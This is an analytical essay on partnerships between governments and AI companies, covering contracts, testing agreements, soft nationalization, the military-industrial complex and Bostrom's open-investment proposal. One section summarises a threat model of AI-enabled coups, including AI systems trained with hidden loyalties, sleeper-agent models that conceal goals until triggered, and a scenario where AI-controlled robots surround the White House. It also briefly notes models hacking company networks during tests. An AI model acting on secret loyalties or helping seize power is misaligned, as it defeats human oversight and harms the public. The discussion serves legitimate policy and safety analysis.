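# Public-private AGI partnerships and the fusion of state and corporate power

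## What a public-private AGI partnership is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions differ. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines it as AI that equals or beats people in every cognitive area. Governments' dealings with AI companies already cover models on sale or close to release, before either standard has been met.

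Here, an AI company means a firm, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable models. Training a model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough chips can run the model. Control over AI therefore depends on who holds the weights, whose computers run them, who may use the model and for what, and who decides when to release it.

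A public-private AGI partnership is any arrangement in which a government and an AI company share ownership, operation or control of advanced AI. People disagree sharply about how such arrangements affect power. They could lead to fusion, in which state and corporate power join and neither restrains the other, or to a dual veto, in which nothing important proceeds unless both the government and the company agree. In many real disputes, one side prevails. This is called compulsion when the government overrides the company's refusal through law, blacklisting or threats, and capture when the company overrides the government's objection through lobbying, personal ties or the government's dependence on it.

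### What each side brings

The state can coerce. It can legislate, prosecute, order a firm to fill government contracts first, or bar it from federal business. It has very large budgets. It can also classify information, after which disclosing it without permission can be a crime.

AI companies want some of this for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse cites research by RAND, a policy institute that does much of its work for the US government. RAND found that companies may need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. The companies also look to Washington for chips, electricity, building permits, contracts and access to foreign markets. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in The Cairo Review, gives this dependence as one reason the US is drawing closer to them.

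The leading AI companies understand their technology better than regulators do, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, so a sudden advance may catch governments unprepared. Companies own or rent the largest clusters of AI chips. They lobby with money and with the standing of being the only people who can explain their products. Trade-secret law also lets them keep technical and commercial information from competitors and, in practice, from the public.

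The same information can be both classified and a trade secret. Classification binds the company's employees, and trade-secret law binds officials who receive the company's confidential information. A test result shared between them can therefore be closed to outsiders on both grounds, and lifting one restriction leaves the other in place.

### Six forms, from lightest to heaviest

Partnerships range from a government purchase to a government takeover, and the table orders them by how large a role the government takes on. A company can have more than one kind, as OpenAI does with its usage contract with the US military and its testing agreement with a civilian agency.

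| Form | Who owns the model | Who runs it | Who can stop it | What the public can read | Example or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage contract | Company | Company, for government users | Company, if the government breaks the terms; government, by ceasing to buy | Clauses that either side publishes | OpenAI and the US Department of War, 2026 |
| Voluntary testing or access agreement | Company | Company; government testers get access | Company decides on release; officials can advise and press | Announcements; seldom the results | US testing agreements with five companies |
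| Compelled supply under emergency law | Company | Company, on the government's priorities | The President; courts, if the company sues | The statute, and any order that becomes public | Legal power; for models, a proposal |
| Government shareholding or golden share | Company, with the state as part-owner or veto-holder | Company | Company management; the government too, where it holds a veto | Company filings and deal announcements | Exists in chips and steel; for AI companies, a proposal |
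| Contractor-operated project | Government owns the site and, depending on the contract, the model | Contractor | The government agency in charge | Budgets and parts of contracts; little of any classified work | National laboratories; the Genesis Mission comes nearest in AI |
| Single state project formed from merged companies | Government | Government, with the companies' former staff | The President, or a board if Congress creates one | Whatever the government leaves unclassified | Proposal |

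In a usage contract, the government buys access to a model much as another large customer would, and the argument is over how it may use the model. OpenAI reached such a deal in February 2026 with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The deal covers classified systems, and OpenAI published the clauses it considered relevant in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", a version of the "all lawful uses" clause, which leaves the limits to the law and not to the supplier. One exception is that the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control.

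OpenAI kept several controls in return. It runs the model in the cloud and does not provide copies to run on military devices. It controls the "safety stack" (the filters and monitoring around the model), places security-cleared engineers alongside the department's users, and may terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from commercial sellers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a separate agreement. The two sides agreed these terms during the department's dispute with Anthropic, which wanted two uses ruled out regardless of what the law allowed.

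The strength of the contract's limits depends partly on whether they change with the law. OpenAI says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so loosening those rules later would not widen the permitted uses. The published clauses support this only in part. They give a date for the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but elsewhere they refer to "applicable law", which could easily be read as the law at the time of use.

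A voluntary testing agreement lets officials test a model but leaves the decision to release it to the company. In the US, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, does this testing. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A new administration can therefore change the terms without a new law. The Commerce Department took down a web page about the three newer agreements shortly after posting it, according to The Cairo Review.

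On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that adds a second channel, centred on the intelligence services. The director of the NSA, after consulting other security officials, decides which systems count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access for up to 30 days. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) described this as a period before wider release, while Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says the 30 days run up to release to "other trusted partners". Companies often give selected partners a model well before the public gets it, so on that reading the government sees it earlier still. The order contains no licensing requirement. However, The Cairo Review relays reports that AI executives now believe officials expect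 early access and continuous consultation around big launches, which suggests that participation is less voluntary than it looks. The same doubt applies to the self-policing accord that six technology companies signed with Trump in September 2026, which NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) covered.

Under compelled supply, the government orders a company to provide goods or services instead of negotiating for them. The main US statute is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President require firms to accept and prioritize defence orders. Its known use on AI companies is narrower. President Biden's 2023 executive order used it to require developers to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Ordering a company to supply or adapt a model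 would go much further than requiring it to report information. In June 2026, The Cairo Review still listed such priority measures among the tools officials might use.

A government can also take a stake in a company. An ordinary minority stake gives it a share of the profits and perhaps some votes. A golden share gives it a veto over named company decisions, whatever its financial stake. The US government has recently acquired many of these interests. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that number in December 2026, citing an analysis by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. The article describes a golden share in U.S. Steel, about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and other holdings mostly in minerals and chips. None of the companies it names trains frontier models.

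Government shareholding in AI companies themselves is still only an idea, but one under discussion. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested a 5 percent stake for US sovereign funds. India may take such a stake first. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes reports that New Delhi could take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, as a result of the public support it has received. This would exchange public computing power for public equity, and the same arrangement could easily extend to any company that trains on state-funded computers.

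In a contractor-operated project, the government owns the facility or programme and a private organisation runs it under contract. Most of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories work this way, including those that design nuclear weapons. The closest AI equivalent is the department's Genesis Mission, which aims to build AI systems for science using the laboratories' computers and working with companies. It is not an AGI project, and the companies continue to develop their own models outside it.

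A single state project would end that parallel activity. Hastings-Woodhouse analyses, without endorsing, a scenario in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct control. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the government might not need to seize any company. If it used emergency powers to direct the available chips to its own project, nobody else could carry out a large training run. She adds that it is contested whether the government could do this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In her design, a board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress would approve each new training run, and technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause.

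That scenario assumes that AI is too powerful to leave in private hands. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* instead proposes that if investors conclude the companies have little financial value, the US should convert them into national laboratories under democratic control. These two routes to public ownership would produce quite different institutions, since a government that buys failing firms has less reason to classify everything than one that takes over what it sees as a weapon.

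### Soft nationalization

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, developed the idea of soft nationalization in 2024 from the observation that a government can get most of what it might want from an AI company without owning it. Soft nationalization is growing state control over AI companies through contracts, regulation and emergency law, without taking ownership, whereas total nationalization gives the state full ownership and control. Their list of instruments also included measures closer to total nationalization, namely government seats on company boards and minority shareholdings. They presented soft nationalization as a forecast of US behavior, not a recommendation.

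Cheng and Katzke were arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had predicted earlier that year that Washington would end up gathering AI research into one government-led project. They thought this unlikely for three reasons. Officials would fear that the US would lose its technical lead if they removed competition and private incentives. The legal and financial obstacles would be unprecedented, because the parent companies of several AI laboratories were each worth more than a trillion dollars and the laboratories were closely integrated with the rest of the business. And the government could meet its security needs more cheaply by other means.

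The last reason is the most important to the argument. If lighter instruments give officials what they want, the argument only requires that seizure be more trouble than the alternative, not that it be impossible. Cheng and Katzke sorted the instruments into thirteen groups and tied many of them to precedents, such as the resident inspectors whom the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants, or the government's majority holding in General Motors in 2009. In their illustrative scenarios, the target of full acquisition is a biotechnology startup in 2035, small enough for a government to buy, whose AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses.

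Critics replied that these reasons treat AI as a normal technology. A government that came to believe superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was close, and possibly catastrophic, would find a way to overcome the compensation claims and lawsuits. Cheng and Katzke's side accepted that total nationalization might be the eventual outcome, but argued that policymakers might need three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers and would use lighter measures in the meantime. So the disagreement is mostly about how alarmed officials become and how quickly. Some evidence on the speed came in October 2026, two years after the forecast, when Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the country's top intelligence official would lead a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. No one in Washington was using that title in 2024, though a title proves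 little about what officials believe.

Owning advanced AI is different from controlling it, though the word "nationalization" tends to hide the distinction. A government can have a great deal of say over uses that touch security (cyber operations, weapons, keeping technology from China) while owning none of the company and having little influence over its commercial products. A golden share gives a government a veto with little or no investment. A government can also own AI with little control over it. Kalash proposes that governments hold AI shares through a ring-fenced public fund, with capped or suspended votes, so that the state would profit without directing anything. A contractor-operated laboratory can belong entirely to the government while the contractor's staff make most of the daily technical decisions.

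The table therefore lists separately who owns a project, who runs it and who can stop it. Control may also vary by decision within a single company. For example, officials may have the final word on foreign customers and the company on training methods, while it is unclear who decides on release.

### How far it has gone

The Cairo Review describes a likely American path in which government involvement escalates in stages. The government first gains visibility through reports, model tests and incident notices. It then moves to conditional permission, where officials have a say over certain releases, training runs or customers. The third stage is operational integration, with classified versions of models, priority access to chips and power, and agencies that rely on the systems for daily work. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these arrangements fall short, or after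 a crisis.

The events of 2026 do not fit these stages neatly. On paper, the June executive order belongs to the visibility stage. But that same month the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and this amounted to conditional permission in practice. According to Anthropic, officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, but gave no evidence or specifics. Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had reportedly alerted them. Anthropic held that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. The Cairo Review concludes that cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the decision, and it leaves open which of them had the authority to make it.

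Operational integration has also begun. According to reports in early June, the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and The Cairo Review states that Anthropic has placed software engineers inside the agency. In 2024, Cheng and Katzke expected the government to station permanent liaisons inside AI companies. Most of the published 2026 arrangements instead place company staff inside government, with OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Department of War and Anthropic's at the NSA. These engineers can monitor how the government uses the model, but they also make the government more dependent on the company.

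Whether any of this amounts to nationalization depends largely on the definition. Kalash argues that nationalization has already begun, because he counts equity stakes, subsidies, procurement dependence, export controls and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review says the US is not close to formal nationalization but that soft nationalization is under way. The two agree on the facts, and both think seizure is unlikely in the near term. Kalash's list is probably too broad to be useful by itself, since many defence suppliers and a fair number of farms would qualify. A narrower test is whether the government can overrule the company's own decisions. By that test, the Fable 5 restriction, which involved no government ownership, matters more than any of the shareholdings so far.

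The Chinese state can control much of what AI companies do without owning them. China's leading AI developers are mostly private firms, but the state registers their models, reviews their security, sets data rules, and influences who gets computing power and public contracts. An essay in the Cairo Review calls this steering and argues that it gives Beijing less need to seize companies. Chinese planners also seem to recognise that a company may fall behind under heavier control if it loses its best researchers or answers mainly to bureaucrats. The essay sees the opposite danger in the United States, where companies keep wide autonomy until a crisis forces a rushed and legally improvised intervention. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly finds no predictable balance of power between AI firms and the US government at present.

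## The case that partnership joins state coercion to corporate secrecy

People who fear fusion care more about whether Washington and the companies still have reasons to oppose each other than about which has the upper hand at a given moment. They argue that after enough years of working together, a government that can coerce and a company that can keep secrets and lobby will come to want the same things. Outsiders would then face the powers of both, and neither partner would have much interest in exposing the other. Writers on the American arms industry made this argument decades before anyone applied it to AI.

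### The power elite, the complex and the triangle

The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the heads of the largest corporations, the military high command and the top of the federal executive had come to make the most important American decisions together. In Mills's account, companies had also dominated government in the decades after the Civil War, when they bought senators and judges, but they did so from outside a weak state. In the 1930s politicians balanced business against farmers and organised labour, and no group could control the government for long. The Second World War ended that balance because corporate executives entered government to direct war production and kept their influence afterwards. A seemingly permanent military threat then gave generals and manufacturers a shared interest in military spending.

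Mills did not think this was a plot. The elite had factions and clashing ambitions, and it came together only on some issues and in times of crisis. Its unity came mostly from a common outlook, which people acquired by moving between top jobs in business, the military and government. One of his examples was Charles Wilson, the General Motors executive who became secretary of defense. Mills dismissed the sale of shares by such appointees as a "purifying ritual", since their friends, training and loyalties stayed in the corporate world. If he was right, ordinary conflict-of-interest rules would do little to make a former AI executive independent in office.

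He also argued that the institutions that should have prevented this were weak. Congress had sunk to the middle levels of power, the country had almost no politically neutral civil service with real executive skill, and official secrecy kept large decisions out of public debate.

According to The New Republic's *Whatever Happened to the Power Elite?*, conservatives and liberals both derided the book because most American thinkers then saw government as a neutral umpire among competing interest groups. The public also worried about the state and business separately. In a 1966 Gallup poll, 48 percent called big government the biggest threat to the country's future and 14 percent chose big business. Mills's theory leaves little room for choosing between them. Jacobin's *Reading C. Wright Mills in the Age of Trump* (2026) applies the theory to today's leaders and stresses that Mills thought the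 elite was often incompetent.

President Eisenhower reached a similar worry from the opposite direction, as a general and a Republican who had spent eight years resisting pressure for larger military budgets. In his televised farewell on 17 January 1961, which the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)* reproduces in full, he named the "military-industrial complex" and warned of its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought". The term has since come to mean the armed forces, their suppliers and the legislators who fund them, seen as a bloc with shared interests. The words "sought or unsought" allow for harm that nobody planned. Eisenhower also said that the country needed its new permanent arms industry, and he wanted citizens to watch it.

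A less quoted passage of the speech concerns science. Research had become expensive, and the federal government paid for a growing share of it. Military research budgets rose from $23 million in 1938 to more than $1.6 billion in 1945, half of it for the Manhattan Project, according to figures collected in *Beyond the Iron Triangle* (Salisbury 2024). Eisenhower warned that government money might come to dominate the nation's scholars, and that public policy might "become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". The second warning fits AI more closely than the one about arms makers does, because many of the people best able to explain the most capable models to officials work for the companies that sell them.

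Gordon Adams, an analyst at the Council on Economic Priorities, turned these warnings into a more specific model in *The Politics of Defense Contracting* (1981). His "iron triangle" consists of the defence bureaucracy, the contractors and the members of Congress who oversee both. Adams traced the contractors' influence through their Washington offices, campaign contributions, hiring of government staff and seats on federal advisory committees. He thought that the three groups had built their own policymaking system, separate from the normal one, and worked to keep outsiders out. In time they became "unwitting victims of their own isolation" and sincerely believed that their own interest was the public's. He proposed a modest remedy, in which companies would disclose more and Congress and the public would scrutinise them more closely.

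### How the merger would happen

Put together, these writers supply a mechanism in which no participant needs bad motives.

State and corporate power begin to fuse when the state comes to depend on a firm. An agency starts as a customer with a choice of suppliers, then loses that choice as its staff learn one system and its own experts leave. *Outsourcing National Defense* argues that the US can no longer carry out its defence strategy without contractors, and cites an estimate by Ash Carter, a defense secretary under President Obama, that the Defense Department awards about ten million contracts a year. The private bodies that run the nuclear weapons laboratories are an extreme case of this dependence. Advanced AI increases it. Salisbury finds that military technology was usually ahead of civilian technology until the 1990s but now trails it in many areas, so the Pentagon must buy from large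 civilian firms that do not see themselves as part of the defence industry.

Dependence would be less dangerous if outsiders could inspect the work, but the overlap of classification and trade secrecy makes that hard. Mills argued that decision-makers benefit from any secrecy imposed on people in a position to observe them. The scientist Lee DuBridge, who had run the wartime Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned in 1949 that science dependent on weapons programmes would suffocate in "mobilised secrecy".

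Contractors then use contract money to gain political influence. They contribute to campaigns and lobby, and Salisbury describes how defence companies also place subcontracts in the districts of influential legislators. Military contracts create jobs in identifiable places, so voters can connect a lost job to a particular vote, which they can seldom do with other federal programmes. This step probably applies least well to AI, because a contract for access to a model brings few jobs to any one district, and AI companies can fund political spending with money from commercial customers and investors.

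People also move between government and companies. Mills thought this movement reinforced itself, because a company that deals with the state benefits from promoting someone who has worked there, and a politician who depends on corporate decisions benefits from appointing someone with corporate experience. AI companies now have staff working alongside military and intelligence users, for example at the Department of War and the NSA, though these engineers have much less power than the generals and bankers Mills had in mind.

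The last and most serious step in the argument is that each side does for the other what it may not do itself. Jon Michaels's *Privatization's Pretensions* (2010) describes one version, the "workaround," in which officials outsource a task, supposedly for efficiency, and thereby reach a policy goal that would otherwise be legally out of reach or much harder to achieve. Michaels argued that this expands the executive's freedom at the expense of legislators and courts. Critics usually cite the warrantless wiretapping after 2001, which relied on telephone companies. The state can also sometimes do what a company cannot, such as barring the company's competitors from the market or making it a crime for its employees to talk.

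With all five steps in place, an official who suspects that a supplier's product is unsafe cannot easily switch to another product or publish her evidence. The legislators she might alert may have received money from the supplier, and her next job may be with the supplier. No one has threatened her, and everyone involved may believe that they are protecting the country.

The events of 2026 support only part of this picture. Dependence and shared secrecy clearly exist, but the most relevant published term on workarounds bars one. OpenAI and the Department of War agreed to prohibit deliberate surveillance of Americans using data bought from commercial sellers. A government and a contractor that had fully merged would have had little reason to add this term, except for show. Its value depends on enforcement that outsiders cannot easily observe.

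### The civil servant as a missing check

The lack of a neutral civil service, which Mills mentioned almost in passing, is central for Michaels, a law professor at UCLA. In *Constitutional Coup* (2017), he argues that American government acquired a second separation of powers, inside the agencies, in the mid-twentieth century. Pojanowski's review of the book, *Reconstructing an Administrative Republic* (2018), lays out the structure. Agency heads, whom the president appoints, stand in for the president. Career civil servants, whom the law protects from dismissal for political reasons, play a role like judges'. Members of the public, who have a legal right to comment on proposed rules, stand in for Congress. Friction among the three is supposed to keep any of them from using an agency's power arbitrarily.

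Contracting removes two of the three, the civil service and the public. A tenured official can tell an agency head that a plan is unlawful or will not work, and keep her job. A contractor wants the next contract, so it has good reason to agree. The public also loses its place, because contractors face lighter regulation and are harder to monitor. That leaves an agency head, who answers to the president, working with paid and compliant firms. Michaels also counts it as privatization when the civil service is remade on business lines, for example by making civil servants easier to dismiss. Michaels (2018) summarizes the book in *You're So Vain, You Probably Think This Book's About You*, where he writes that businesslike government "is about political power, not economic efficiency", so showing that it saves taxpayers money would not answer his objection.

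Mills thought corporate executives had come to dominate the politicians, whereas Michaels thinks the president gains the most. Both would call the result fusion, but Mills describes something closer to capture, and Michaels something closer to a state that uses companies to escape its own rules.

A recent dispute over military AI may illustrate the missing civil servant Michaels describes. The Pentagon has signed contracts under which AI companies are to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", meaning predictions of the dangers their own future products might pose. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, criticised this in comments to The Intercept. She pointed to disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their models had broken into other companies' networks during testing, and doubted that such firms were fit to design the safeguards.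 She also saw a conflict of interest, and a "subversion of democratic processes" when companies decide how much risk is acceptable in matters of life and death.

The contracts' stated aim of avoiding strategic surprise is reasonable, and the companies know things about upcoming models that nobody else does. A company's forecast is harmless as one input among several, but it becomes a problem if the Pentagon has no staff able to reject it. That depends on how many independent evaluators the government employs and whether they have access to the models.

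Pojanowski, a critic of Michaels, points out that private contractors are older than the protected civil service. The early republic relied on privateers, and later the government used Pinkerton detectives and paid private collectors to recover taxes. On this reading, the decades between the 1930s and the 1970s, when tenured officials played a larger part, are the exception, and Congress could restrict contracting whenever it chose. This is a good objection to the claim that privatization is unconstitutional, but a weaker one to the claim that it is dangerous, since the early federal government was small and privateers could not watch a whole population.

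Alexander Volokh, in *Privatization and the Elusive Employee-Contractor Distinction*, argues that there is no inherent moral difference between government employees and contractors, because the state always acts through private individuals who do things for money, some of whom happen to be employees. He accepts that the two groups may behave differently, but thinks this must be determined case by case. That seems right, and it makes Michaels's argument depend on whether contractors are in fact more compliant than employees.

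It is far from obvious that an AI company would agree to what an agency asks. Michaels's contractor agrees because the agency can replace it. The mechanism above starts from a company that the agency cannot replace, and such a company can refuse, as Anthropic did over surveillance and weapons. The two arguments can be combined, because a firm may be hard for the military to replace and still need the president's favour for chips, permits and export licences. But an argument for fusion has to show that the firm depends on the president, and cannot infer this from the military's dependence on the firm.

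### Coups with AI in place of people

An AI system might be far more compliant than any contractor. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, starts from the observation that even dictators need other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can refuse to sign, and their reluctance to carry out illegal orders has been an important limit on rulers. AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove that limit by letting a leader replace those people. Forethought describes three risk factors. It did not write the report as a case against partnerships, and it worries about company executives as much as heads of state. But a close tie between a company and a head of state would make each factor worse.

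One factor is AI systems' open loyalty to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they must obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which takes priority, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders. The supplier is one of the few parties that could insist on settling this before delivery, but it has a strong reason to leave it vague if its business depends on that leader.

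Another danger is secret loyalty, where someone trains an AI system to serve a hidden master while it appears to work normally. Forethought thinks company leaders are the most likely to do this because they control training. In 2025 it judged that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model undetected would be very difficult. This could change once AI systems do most of the research, since fewer employees would be there to notice and each compromised generation could build the next. Detecting a hidden loyalty may require access to the model's internal workings and training data. Government auditors are the obvious people to demand it, but a head of state who is close to the company can call them off or classify what they find. A close partnership also lets the company put a disloyal system into an army, which it cannot do alone, and gives the state the expertise to train one, which it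 may lack.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, meaning that a few people have capabilities nobody else can match. Forethought expects heads of state to demand the strongest models on national security grounds, and executives to demand them for productivity or legal reasons. If the company and the government are independent of each other, each can object to the other's demand or at least make it public. If they are close, they can grant each other access and hide the arrangement from rival companies and the legislature. The early-access channel in the June 2026 executive order is a similar but milder arrangement, with a stated limit of 30 days. Forethought worries that once AI speeds up its own development, even a few months' lead could be an enormous advantage.

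The results might be bad for presidents too. In Forethought's longest scenario, the US government centralises AI development in a single project in 2030. The project's director gradually replaces its researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to himself into every later system, including the military's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director has robots surround the White House.

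All of these arguments rest on scenarios. The factors require AI well beyond the systems of April 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to deploy it widely. The evidence supports parts of the mechanism. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that conceal their goals until a trigger appears, and past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Hacking ability has since advanced, as the test incidents Khlaaf cited show, but breaking into a company's network falls far short of taking over an army. The claim that close ties aggravate the risk is therefore an inference about incentives, though I think a fairly strong one.

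Forethought's remedies complicate the case further. They include more government oversight of AI companies, technical staff in both the executive and the legislature, government contract terms that forbid assisting coups, and several suppliers for military AI. Some ties between state and company would therefore lower the risk of a coup. A company that answers to a legislature, an inspector and several customers is much harder to recruit for a coup than one that deals mainly with the president's office.

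### What the critics of the "complex" get right

One objection to Mills and Eisenhower is that the military-industrial complex has not been very successful at protecting its funding. US defence spending was about 9 percent of the economy when Eisenhower gave his speech and about 3 percent in the early 2020s. Budgets can grow while their share of the economy shrinks, so the fall in arms production after the Cold War is better evidence. Salisbury cites estimates that US arms production in 1997 was 56 percent of its 1987 level, compared with 78 percent in France and 90 percent in Britain. If contractors controlled the budget, they should have been able to prevent a cut that deep.

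But spending may be a poor measure of dependence. Salisbury finds that during those years of low spending, the federal government encouraged defence companies to merge, and the few large contractors that resulted dominated the following decade. The government was buying less, but it also had fewer firms to buy from. For AI, more useful measures are how many companies could take over a given job and how long the switch would take.

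Governments have also cancelled large programmes over contractors' objections. In 1991 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the Navy's A-12 attack aircraft, and the two contractors fought the decision in court until 2014. President Carter halted the B-1 bomber in 1977, but President Reagan revived it in 1981, so that case supports both sides. These cases show that contractors do not always win, but they are weak evidence of whether contractors win more often than their products deserve. Answering that would take a comparison across many programmes, including those that got no news coverage.

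A more damaging objection is to the word "complex" itself, which suggests that the armed forces, companies and legislators act together, the very point in dispute. Carroll Pursell, a historian who edited a 1972 collection on the subject, complained that critics tended to list "a handful of interconnections which seem inappropriate" and then imply misdeeds they could not prove. Mills is vulnerable to this complaint, since he conceded that there was reason to suspect, but by the nature of the case no proof, that part of the elite's activity stayed hidden. If secrecy explains the missing evidence, it is hard to see what evidence could count against him.

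Salisbury drops the triangle and argues that the military, government, industry and universities are each made up of smaller parts with different motives, and that the connections among them change over time. She reads waste and gaps in capability as signs that nobody is in charge. In her account, the complex still distorts procurement and the wider economy, but as a side effect of many separate decisions. AI in 2026 looks more like her description than like a triangle. Amazon reportedly alerted officials to the weakness in Anthropic's model, and the Department of War fought one AI company while signing a contract with another.

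This weakens the claim that the state and the AI industry are merging as wholes. It weakens Forethought's argument much less, because that argument does not depend on either being unified. One head of state and one company chief would be enough if the company's systems were already doing the work of people who could have refused.

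## The case that each side checks the other

Some writers think the danger is a single controller, and that a partnership between the state and a company is one way to avoid having one. A president who wants to use an AI company's models against his opponents needs the company's cooperation, and a chief executive with similar ambitions faces a government that can prosecute her. A state project with its own models and staff, by contrast, needs no one else's consent. Writers on the arms industry and on surveillance made versions of this argument before anyone applied it to AGI.

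### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposed that ordinary corporations build AGI under the laws of a host government and that people and governments worldwide be able to buy their shares. He presented this as one option to compare with others and tentatively concluded that it looked attractive. The current system already roughly fits this model, since Alphabet and Meta are publicly traded and large investors from friendly countries can probably negotiate stakes in privately held AI companies. Supporting the proposal therefore partly means opposing departures from the current system, such as nationalization.

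In the fullest version, a single American company leads. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, may buy shares up to a limit of perhaps 20 percent per country. Washington can subsidise the company, hinder its competitors and let it buy them without antitrust trouble. It also keeps the power to block unsafe products and to halt work on more advanced models until the company meets safety and security standards. To win investors' confidence, Washington promises not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits, and the company uses legal devices and data centres in several countries to make seizure difficult. Another version has several companies and drops the special favours, and Bostrom does not choose between the two.

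He lists several advantages over a state-run "Manhattan project for AGI", including a lower chance of extreme concentrations of power. He attributes this partly to "a kind of dual veto or power structure" in which company and government both have significant power. In an online discussion of the paper, he explained that a company under a host government can decline to build or release a system it thinks too risky, and the government can forbid one that fails its standards. A private project therefore needs both to favour it, whereas a state project needs just the government's consent. He claimed only that there is potential for extra checks, and called the issue complicated.

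The other reason is that a company is part of civil society, which is more transparent than a project run by the security services. His example is the original Manhattan Project. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

It is less clear than the proposal suggests who would hold the company's half of the veto. Bostrom argues that open investment is fairer than nationalization by comparing Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A US state project comes out at about 0.96, even if every American has an equal stake, because it leaves out the other 95.8 percent of humanity. These figures measure ownership, but votes can be distributed quite differently. Bostrom's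 own example has three classes of share, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes, with the last perhaps going to founders. If founders held 1 percent of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the one-vote class, the founders would cast about 91 percent of the votes, so the company's consent would depend on a few people.

The strength of a company's veto also depends on how many companies there are. If there are several, one that refuses to build something harmful may find that a competitor builds it instead. Bostrom sees this as a reason to have one company, or very few, if one wants the leading developer to have real influence. But a single company that the government has subsidised, protected from competitors and excused from antitrust law depends on the government's favour for its position. It would therefore have more to lose by refusing, even though its refusal would be more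 effective.

Oversight is also difficult because AI may move faster than regulation, which takes months or years to write. Much will therefore depend on the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time. Bostrom thinks effective government oversight in these conditions may require "an unusually close coupling" of company and government, and he suggests regular meetings with a dedicated task force, officials stationed inside the company, or a standing oversight board. C. Wright Mills would have expected such close contact to produce a common outlook. Officials need the contact to know when to object, but over time it may make them less willing to do so.

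His protections against seizure have a similar flaw. He expects defence contractors' usual political methods to work less well for AGI companies, because these companies will employ few people relative to their value and may be blamed for job losses. So he wants political and economic elites to own shares in them. But a senator with a large holding has a personal reason to oppose expensive safety rules as well as expropriation. Measures that protect a company from the government thus tend to make it harder for the government to refuse the company's demands.

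One of the suggested protections avoids this problem. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to the company's data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. For instance, two-thirds of the countries might be able to stop the data centres, while no single country could. This adds a veto that neither the company nor Washington controls. It is also the protection an American government would be least likely to accept.

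### Objections to the proposal

Some critics doubted that the US government could credibly promise to leave such a company alone, given how the Trump administration had treated other commitments. Bostrom replied in the discussion that this was an overstatement, since foreign investors still want American assets and the interest rate on 30-year government bonds is not high by historical standards. He added that if the world trusts American financial commitments and property law more than other American promises, that is a reason to build on property law.

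Secure property rights protect investors' money much better than they protect the company's power to refuse. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, but does not forbid the taking. The government could therefore pay every shareholder in full and still end the company's power to refuse.

The same doubt applies more strongly to China, where the government limits foreign investment and has a great deal of control over domestic firms. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, Bostrom responds that unsuitable laws make a country less likely to adopt the model but don't make the model less desirable there. This distinction matters little to anyone who values the dual veto, though, because a company that cannot refuse the state provides no check, no matter who owns its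 shares.

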